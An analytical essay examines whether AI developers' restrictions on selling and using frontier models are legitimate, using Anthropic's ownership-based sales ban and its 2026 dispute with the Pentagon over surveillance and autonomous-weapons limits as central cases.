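# Do AI companies have legitimate standards for restricting how they sell frontier models?

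## What developers restrict, and what would make a restriction legitimate

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) set conditions on who may buy access, what buyers may do with the models and what happens to buyers who break the rules. In the United States, the companies write most of these conditions themselves, and customers accept them by clicking a button or signing a contract.

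Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced one such condition in September 2025. It already refused to sell in certain countries, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the refusal to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation operates. So a logistics firm in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company cannot buy Claude, even for a task like sorting invoices. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, knew of no earlier formal and public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

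Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such companies could use Claude to build things that end up serving a hostile military, or to improve their own models and compete with American firms. Anthropic also cited its commitment to seeing that AI advances "democratic interests". The firm in Singapore might accept some of these reasons and reject others, and it could fairly ask which one explains the refusal. This restriction, like every other that a developer places on its models, raises the question of whether the developer is applying a standard that others have reason to accept or imposing its own view of what is best.

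### The instruments

Most restrictions start in a usage policy, the part of a developer's terms that lists what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains fifteen groups of prohibitions that bind every user, from weapons design to election interference. It also sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as requiring a qualified person to review Claude's recommendation on a diagnosis or a loan before anyone relies on it. A team at Anthropic monitors use and may warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are shorter and work in much the same way. One clause bars use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval".

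Developers build safeguards into the product itself by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running a separate filter over requests and answers. A usage policy governs what the user does, whereas Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, uses the term "model behavior policy" for rules about what the model does. Enforcement through safeguards is automatic but imprecise. Anthropic concedes that a blocked request "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so a safeguard can stop a customer who has broken no rule. The usage policy supports these safeguards by prohibiting jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces what it was trained to refuse.

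Vetted access loosens those safeguards for customers the developer has approved. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for Claude with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards around that use and the partner's compliance commitments, and each exception covers only that partner and that use. Anthropic gives itself wider discretion with government customers. It may tailor the restrictions in a contract to the customer's public mission and legal authority if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining protections are adequate. Developers enforce the limits on vetted access mainly at the application stage, when they can turn applicants down.

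Limits by country or ownership are access restrictions because they depend on who the customer is rather than what the customer does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its list of supported regions part of the contract. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services", and Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is in breach. Ownership is harder to check than location, because a billing address shows where a firm is but gives little evidence of who holds its shares.

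A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, gives up most of these controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer cannot monitor its use or cut it off, and has only the licence to rely on. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date to request separate permission, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. To enforce such a licence, a developer would have to find the breach and go to court, and it is uncertain how much of the licence a court would uphold. Klyman still expects most corporate users to comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk.

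### What surveys of the terms found

The rules differ a good deal between companies. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute's, in Abu Dhabi, just 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, while weapons and surveillance each appeared in only 7. These figures are now out of date, and the number of named prohibitions doesn't measure how strict a policy is, because all 30 also banned unlawful content in general.

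A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and sorted them into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15. Only four categories appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the company's own platform. A blank in the paper's table may not mean that a company has no rule. The table shows nothing for Google under attacks on computer systems, though Google's prohibited use policy has named malware since at least December 2024. The paper's more useful finding is that some honest users cannot tell whether a rule covers them. Psychologists often deceive participants in experiments, with ethical approval, and Anthropic's clauses on deceptive techniques leave it unclear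 whether they may use Claude to do so. Security researchers needed OpenAI's approval for national security work, and Davidson and colleagues found no link to any procedure for getting it.

The public knows much less about enforcement. An earlier post by Klyman, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, drew on a 2023 index of 10 leading developers. Three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. In a 2024 follow-up covering 14 developers, 10 disclosed some detail about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users received a justification. Disclosure seems to have improved somewhat, but the samples differ, so the trend is rough. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which could mean that nobody broke the rules or that Google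 wasn't checking for violations.

How a customer can contest a use restriction depends on the contract's dispute clauses. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 products, downloaded between January and May 2025. It covers copyright and dispute clauses but not use restrictions. In 96.5 percent of the products, one party may change the terms without the other's consent, and 76 of the 86 expressly give that power to the provider alone. Just over half, 47 products, allow changes without meaningful notice. An arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, appears in 54.7 percent, though most of those clauses exempt some claims, usually small ones. Anthropic's commercial terms are better than many on notice, with 30 days for most changes, but they also require arbitration and exclude any liability for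 losses that a suspension causes.

Some scholars conclude from such evidence that companies should not make these rules, or at least not alone. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, studied 13 services in early 2023 and argued that democratically made law should control the risks. They admitted that legislation moves slowly and that company terms were probably the most significant form of governance in the meantime. Klyman wrote of a "lack of legitimacy" because nobody elected these firms to decide how people may use a general-purpose technology. This is a serious charge, but it needs more explanation, because other sellers are not elected either and the law does not generally require them to be.

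### The legal default

The starting point in American law is *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate, which made soap and toilet articles, told dealers what prices to charge and refused to supply those who charged less. Federal prosecutors indicted the company under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, but the Supreme Court held that the indictment described no offence. A manufacturer in an "entirely private business" may choose whom it deals with, as long as it has no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly. It may also announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell, which is roughly what an AI developer does in a usage policy.

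A seller's freedom to refuse customers has limits. A refusal can break antitrust law when a monopolist uses it to protect its monopoly, or when competitors agree on whom to refuse. A standard that AI companies all adopted together might therefore carry more legal risk than one company's private rule, even if it looked fairer. Federal civil rights law forbids sellers to refuse a contract because of the buyer's race, and it forbids hotels, restaurants and similar places to turn people away because of their religion or national origin. Common carriers such as railways and telephone companies must serve all customers on fair terms, a long-standing duty that some legislators now want to extend to banks.

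None of this requires a seller to have or give a good reason. Anthropic's commercial terms also put customers everywhere outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom under California law, so the American default largely applies to those customers even when they are outside the United States.

### Three meanings of legitimacy

People who call a restriction legitimate may mean that it is legal. In that sense, most restrictions are legitimate under *Colgate*.

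They may instead mean that people accept it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Mark Suchman, 1995) gives the standard definition of this sociological meaning, which is a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate within some shared system of norms and beliefs. Suchman identified three sources of that perception. An audience may benefit from the organisation, judge its conduct morally right, or be so used to it that no alternative comes to mind. Legitimacy in this sense is a fact about an audience, so it can vary between audiences. Officials in Washington may find Anthropic's ownership rule proper while engineers in Singapore find it arbitrary. A survey could establish that both groups hold these views, but it couldn't settle which group is right.

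In the normative sense, a rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, including people who would have chosen a different one. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed an account of this in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They were considering bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules and penalize violations although voters do not elect them. They argued that the consent of states was not enough to make such bodies legitimate, because many states do not represent their people and weak states have little real choice. Global democracy would be enough, but it is not available, so they proposed a more complex standard.

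On Buchanan and Keohane's account, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should not persist in serious injustice, a criterion they called minimal moral acceptability. It should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would provide, and its conduct should roughly match its own declared procedures and goals, which they called institutional integrity. Outsiders need reliable information to judge whether it meets these criteria, and some way to hold it to account and contest the terms of that accountability. The more of the substantive criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution can be legitimate without being fully just.

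It would be odd to hold every software company to the standards Buchanan and Keohane set for a trade regime such as the World Trade Organization, because a company sells something it made, and customers who dislike the terms can often go elsewhere. The analogy becomes stronger when customers can't easily leave. If three or four companies sell the best models and all refuse the same customer, their terms begin to work like regulation for that customer, whatever their legal status.

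### Five questions

Scaled down to fit a seller, these criteria yield five questions.

1. What reason does the company give for the restriction, and could the people it affects accept that reason?
2. Did the company publish the rule before applying it?
3. Does the company apply it evenly to customers in the same position?
4. Can anyone outside the company review the decision?
5. Does the customer have an alternative?

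These questions are a working test for the cases that follow. No court uses them in this form, and one bad answer does not make a restriction illegitimate. The question about reasons replaces moral acceptability and comparative benefit. The questions about prior publication and outside review come from the demand for information and accountability, and the question about whether a rule is applied evenly comes from institutional integrity. The question about alternatives is an imperfect substitute for consent, because staying with a seller expresses agreement only if the customer could have left.

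The first question needs the most analysis because companies restrict their products for at least five kinds of reasons, and some are stronger than others.

Some restrictions are based on the developer's knowledge of how its product behaves. Anthropic knows more than a hospital does about how often Claude makes things up, which supports its demand that a human review diagnoses. Makers of ladders and medicines claim authority on the same basis. That authority weakens as customers learn to test the product for themselves.

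Harm to third parties is a different ground for restriction. A fraud victim, for example, never signed the contract and cannot use it to protect themselves. The company needs no special expertise to restrict sales on this ground, since anyone can examine whether the harm is real.

A company may also restrict a use because it does not want to take part in it. Anthropic bans erotic chats, even between Claude and a consenting adult, and does not explain why in its policy. Concern for its reputation may play a part, but unwillingness is a plausible explanation. Unwillingness can justify a company's decision not to supply something itself, but not an attempt to stop others from supplying it.

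Some restrictions protect the developer's commercial interests. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. A rival's only reason to welcome that rule is the general principle that businesses may protect themselves, and there is always a suspicion that a company will present a commercial rule as a safety rule.

Lastly, a restriction can rest on a contested political judgement, meaning one that informed citizens disagree about and would normally settle through elections and legislation. Examples include the claim that AI should serve the strategic interests of the United States and its allies, and parts of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use. A company may hold such a view and act on it, but its skill in building models gives it no extra authority on political questions, so the restriction's legitimacy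 depends more on the other four questions.

In practice, developers mix these kinds of reasons. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 draws on harm to third parties, commercial interest and political judgement, and the company did not say which would have been enough alone. Outsiders can wrongly infer a developer's reasons. Klyman found that more policies named misinformation than named child sexual abuse material, and took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. Klyman may be right, but every policy in the sample already banned illegal content, so companies had less need to name that material separately.

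### An easy case: malware

Anthropic forbids customers to "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". OpenAI bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity". These are among the least controversial use restrictions.

Anthropic's ban on malicious code rests mainly on harm to third parties, and partly on what the company knows about its product. Ransomware locks up the files of people who have no dealings with Anthropic, and federal law already makes it a crime to damage other people's computers with malicious code. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic explained that it was adding a separate section on computer attacks because models that act on their own brought new risks, including malware creation, which it had seen first-hand and described in a report on misuse of Claude that March. Unlike the criminal law, the ban covers writing the code as well as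 using it. But customers may do lawful security research and build lawful testing tools for systems they own or have the owner's authorisation to test, so a security professional whose job is breaking into networks can accept the rule too.

Anthropic also publishes the rule ahead of time. The archive service ConductAtlas, in its entry *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, captured the current version on 21 October 2026, three weeks before its stated effective date. OpenAI announced its latest changes 30 days ahead. But customers cannot read in advance exactly what the automatic filters will block, so a tester whose work is permitted may still be blocked and have to apply for verification.

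It is harder to establish whether Anthropic applies the ban evenly. On paper, the test is authorisation, and it is the same for every customer. But the clause on government contracts does not list which prohibitions Anthropic may relax, so a state agency could in principle obtain terms that a private firm could not. An outsider would need figures on suspensions and exemptions, by type of customer, to know how the rule works in practice.

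Outside review is the weakest point. OpenAI lets users appeal but decides the appeals itself. Anthropic's commercial customers can take a suspension to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, at some expense and with no prospect of compensation for the interruption. The weakness matters less for malware, because legislatures and courts have already settled most of what is allowed, so an arbitrator could rely on more than the company's opinion. Arbitration would help much less if a company had refused a customer on political grounds.

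A tester blocked by one developer can apply for vetted access, try another developer or run an open-weight model on their own machine. A criminal can also run an open-weight model, which makes the ban less effective but gives the criminal no grievance against Anthropic.

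## Anthropic's two limits on military use and the Pentagon's objection

A ban on malware is easy to defend because most of what it covers is already illegal. Anthropic had no such legal support in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The customer was the government, and it asked only for uses that the law allowed.

### The negotiation

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the talks. In it, Judge Rita Lin listed the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than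 its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a further deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop those two.

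Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology news site, that he had found 25 pages of terms he wanted to remove. He said these included a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with missiles, bombs or other physical force. This is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of 2 March 2026, in which he complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude in warfighting systems that its contract with a prime contractor "clearly permitted". He may have been referring to two different contracts.

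Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December to early March. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes some of them. Michael called the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied that one draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

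On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Two days later Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged that the department was free to choose another contractor and offered to help it switch. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

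### Limits that existed only on paper

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it has delivered Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, it cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

Fortune (2026) reported during the dispute that Anthropic had also built the limits into the model as safeguards. Training does affect what Claude will do, and in 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. But the district court described the usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from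 someone else and then rely on its contractual rights.

Michael described a much more intrusive arrangement. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, traced his anger to a conversation in early December, when Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Claude could help stop them. By Michael's account, Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this "patently false". Michael repeated his account in a court declaration, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

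Even in Michael's account, the phone call would have loosened the limit, because without it the use would have breached the contract. But he is still right that, in practice, an officer with 90 seconds to act can't call a company in San Francisco.

### Anthropic's reasons

By fully autonomous weapons, Amodei meant weapons that choose and attack their targets without any human involvement. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence.

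He refused them for now mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. In a CBS News interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved, and of weapons that might shoot a civilian or fire on their own side. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that Anthropic had based the limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in its own operations.

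That reason is based on Anthropic's knowledge of its product, but it carries less weight here than it would with a hospital, because the department and its cloud providers test each new model themselves before approving it. Anthropic may know more about the error rate, but whether a weapon is reliable enough also depends on what it would replace, and the military knows more about that. A system that stops four missiles out of five would be a poor substitute for a crew that stops them all, but very useful if no crew could react in time.

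Amodei's other reason for the weapons limit concerns how a country keeps control of its armed forces, which is a political question. He imagined one person or a small group controlling ten million drones, and asked who would be able to say no. Armies rely on soldiers to use their common sense. A drone fleet removes that check, and the problem would be worse if the fleet were perfectly reliable.

Anthropic's reasons for the surveillance limit were mostly political. Its one claim about the product was that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei's central argument was about the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These records were once too scattered to reveal much, but AI can now automatically assemble them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole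 population. Amodei wrote that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up, and told CBS that mass domestic surveillance was an abuse of authority even when legal.

Anthropic also has relevant knowledge here, such as how little it would cost to build these profiles with Claude. But concluding that the government should not build them requires a judgement about privacy and security. Amodei agreed that this judgement belonged to Congress, but argued that Anthropic had to keep its restriction until Congress acted, because Congress moves slowly. That argument needs some limit, because a company could use it to justify almost any rule it wished Congress would pass. Amodei's version is more modest because it covers one practice, and the people it protects have no part in the contract and would probably never learn what the government had done with their data.

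Michael thought the surveillance limit was hypocritical. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the department shouldn't do the same. The comparison has some merit as a criticism of Anthropic's own conduct, but unlike the government, a company cannot arrest or prosecute the people whose records it holds.

If Claude became much better, the main reason for the weapons limit would fade, though the question of who controls the drones would remain. The argument for the surveillance limit would grow stronger, because a more capable model could put together more revealing profiles.

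Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". It was unwilling to take part in the restricted uses, which is a good enough reason to decline a sale, and it did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying the same service elsewhere.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon objected more to a supplier setting limits than to the limits themselves. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". A department spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, Futurism reported. Amodei knew of no case in which either limit had hindered anyone. The practical disagreement was greater over weapons, because Michael wanted automated defences, including a planned missile shield partly in space. But Hegseth's position was that no supplier would hold "any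 veto power" over the department, whatever the issue.

Anthropic had no literal veto, since it couldn't stop anything. A contract can still influence decisions, because officials who take it seriously will avoid what it prohibits, and a supplier that objects can decline to provide the next model. Michael feared something more sudden, that Anthropic might pull its software in the middle of an operation. American forces had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and when an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir about it, Michael took the question as a hint of such a withdrawal. Anthropic denied raising any concern beyond routine technical matters. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the department, before the department acted against Anthropic, that he didn't object to this use of Claude.

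The limits left much military activity unrestricted. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview about Claude's reported role in targeting, Amodei discussed the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. The weapons limit concerns systems that select and attack targets with no human involved, so it does not apply to a strike that people order with Claude's help.

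That remark seems to weaken both Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and any claim that the limits protect civilians in general. A developer mainly concerned about innocent deaths would probably also have sought terms on the targeting that people already do with its model.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, gave a more careful version of Hegseth's objection in a post that Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Luckey argued that simple-sounding terms involve hidden policy decisions. A ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Similarly, if a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether guarding a ship during an attack qualifies. Luckey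 wanted those decisions to stay with people voters can remove. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that anyone who wanted a defence company to go beyond the law was asking for a "corporatocracy".

Michael's experience in the talks gives this argument some support, because a rule that its author amends each time someone describes a hard case is not yet clear enough for an army to follow. When he described a swarm of drones attacking a base at night, too many for humans to fight off, Anthropic agreed to an exception. Then he described the missiles, and the discussion began again. He said he couldn't know every exception for a department of three million people.

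But someone must also interpret "all lawful uses", and much of the time, especially in secret programmes, that will be the department's own lawyers. Thompson, who sided with the government on the main question, observed that the National Security Agency had been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting what surveillance the law allows. A supplier doesn't automatically get to decide what its contract means either, since a court can reject its reading. Luckey is right that contract terms can move policy decisions away from elected officials, but he overstates how far these terms would have shifted them to Amodei.

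Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for government oversight of AI, replied that Luckey was using "believe in democracy" in two senses: that elected leaders should command the military, and that private citizens must supply whatever those leaders ask for. Wiblin associated the second with China and North Korea. He granted that a government may reasonably prefer suppliers without moral qualms and end a contract for that reason. He added that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

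Wiblin also cited a poll by YouGov and The Economist. Almost twice as many respondents supported letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products as supported letting the military use them however it wants. He didn't give the percentages, so it's unclear how many people had no view. As he described it, the second option also goes further than the Pentagon's demand, which covered only lawful uses. The poll is decent evidence that company limits had public support. It doesn't show that a company is the right body to set them, and some respondents may have just wanted somebody to restrain the military.

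Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, took a position between the two sides in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He pointed out that defence contracts routinely restrict how the military may use a product. For example, a satellite service may exclude certain countries, and a maker may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But he distinguished technical constraints, such as a jet not being certified above some altitude, from policy constraints, such as the maker forbidding the air force to fly there. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy constraints. He thought that the military probably should not accept such terms and that companies should not try to set them.

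Ball nonetheless concluded that the Pentagon had behaved far worse than Anthropic. The Biden administration had agreed to the terms, and the Trump administration had reviewed and accepted them when it expanded the deal in 2025. If it changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept similar limits. Ball would normally want new policy to come from new laws, but he considered Congress so dysfunctional that people who care about an outcome now look for other ways to achieve it. He also warned against assuming that government control is the same as democratic control.

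Ball's distinction fits the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit. Amodei worded both limits as prohibitions, but he defended the weapons limit largely by warning, as Claude's maker, about what Claude could safely do. Anthropic might have met less resistance if it had written that limit as a certification, with a test for lifting it.

The argument for elected control is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic not to offer them. Luckey said he follows the government's instructions on whom he may sell to, and most defence companies would say the same. But obeying a ban on selling to someone does not commit a company to selling to the government on whatever terms the government chooses.

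### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson agreed with Luckey about elected leaders but called his own argument "much more basic and brutal". He began with international law, which he regards as an expression of power because nobody can enforce it against the strongest states. He then cited Amodei's remark in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasoned, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that. He argued that unless Anthropic accepted a subservient position and left decisions about use to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

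Thompson conceded that current models were nowhere near that powerful, and he did not want Anthropic destroyed. He shared the worry about surveillance but wanted new laws to deal with it. The journalist Nilay Patel read the piece as a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, read it as a case against rule by corporations and noted that Congress was absent from the dispute.

Wiblin objected that Thompson slides from predicting what a powerful government will do to saying that others should accept it. He also doubted that the prediction explained this dispute. A government that feared private companies with the power of nuclear states would presumably regulate all of them, guard their designs against theft and ask Congress for new laws. The actual government instead punished one company over contract terms and signed contracts with that company's rivals.

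Wiblin's argument is stronger than Thompson's. A restriction does not become illegitimate because someone more powerful dislikes it, though Thompson may be right about how states behave, and a company's directors would be foolish to ignore him. If AI could become as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, as Thompson assumes, the public has just as strong an interest in limiting what the executive branch can do with it as in limiting what its owners can do.

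### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's concerns. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wanted a contract covering any use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day.

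OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract's main clauses, which let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes" but bar the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract therefore prohibits what the government's own rules already prohibit, whereas Anthropic's limit applied regardless of those rules. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to current laws and policies even if the government later relaxes them, but in the published wording, only the department's directive on testing autonomous weapons has a date that would clearly fix which version applies.

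The surveillance clause at first barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that ban to existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", and extended the ban to tracking people through commercially bought data, the practice Amodei had complained about. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The added language still opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the department calls incidental. But the new clause is much closer to Anthropic's limit than the original.

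OpenAI also kept practical controls that Anthropic lacked. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. The company says these controls let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Those include a third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself rather than in the cloud, though a weapon with a reliable data link might not. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

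If the filters work as OpenAI describes, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more power to see and block its requests than Anthropic ever had, which seems inconsistent with its objection to vetoes. The difference may be who defines the limits, since OpenAI's contract refers throughout to the government's own laws and policies. Wiblin thought the government had also accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

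The evidence on Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes from the Pentagon. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. By March xAI had joined the classified work, and the Pentagon was trying to bring in Google's models too. Michael said he wanted to give all the companies "the same exact terms" (Fortune, 2026). That was the Pentagon's aim, and either company may still have obtained filters or surveillance wording like OpenAI's. Michael was also not a disinterested source, since financial disclosures show that he held shares in xAI.

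### Notice, even treatment, review and alternatives

The Pentagon knew about both limits before it signed. It had less notice of the exceptions, which Michael says Anthropic worked out scenario by scenario in meetings. In his 26 February statement, Amodei briefly explained each limit but did not say how Anthropic would classify a system that a human supervises without approving each shot.

Anthropic had given the Pentagon looser terms than commercial buyers get, so the Pentagon could hardly complain that it was treated worse than other customers. Amodei told CBS that he would supply every branch of the government under the same two limits. The military may use Claude for offensive cyber operations, while a private security firm may not. The firm might object to this difference, but it lacks the military's legal authority to conduct such operations.

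A court could have interpreted the contract, but no independent body could decide the most important question, which was whether Claude had become reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Amodei named no error rate or test result that would end the limit. He did offer to work with the department on reliability and to try out prototypes in a controlled setting, but he said the department was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. An agreed test with an outside evaluator would have given the Pentagon a way to contest Anthropic's judgement and made Anthropic's claim to know its product much more convincing.

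In February 2026 the Pentagon had no quick substitute for Claude, which until very recently had been the only frontier model available for classified work. An official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now", and Amodei said officers had warned him of a setback of six to twelve months or longer. But OpenAI was ready to sign on the day of the deadline, and Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude during a handover. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department could therefore leave, but for about half a year it would have had to either accept the two limits or do without the model it relied on most.

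## How courts and procurement rules treated those limits

The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from another developer, and nobody in the lawsuits that followed disputed its right to do so. Hegseth instead used two laws that let the government shut out suppliers who endanger its computer systems, and President Trump told every other agency to stop using Claude as well. The courts therefore had to decide whether the government could lawfully respond to Anthropic's limits in this way, not whether Anthropic was right to set them.

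### Two statutes and two courts

Only the Department of Defense can use the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, traces it to a foreign intelligence service's breach of the department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. The secretary may exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

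The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, specifically 41 U.S.C. 4713. Other agencies can use it too, and it defines supply chain risk more broadly. Under that definition, which the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes in full, "any person" can pose the risk, and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". However, the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts. The agency may postpone both if national security urgently requires it.

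Hegseth invoked both laws, so two courts heard the matter. Challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and Anthropic filed a petition there on 9 March. The same day, it sued in federal district court in California over Trump's order, Hegseth's public announcement and the designation under the older law.

On 26 March Judge Lin in California blocked the government's actions while the case before her continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a military conflict.

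### The California ruling

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim. In the most extreme measure, Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers had already conceded before the judgment that no statute allowed this.

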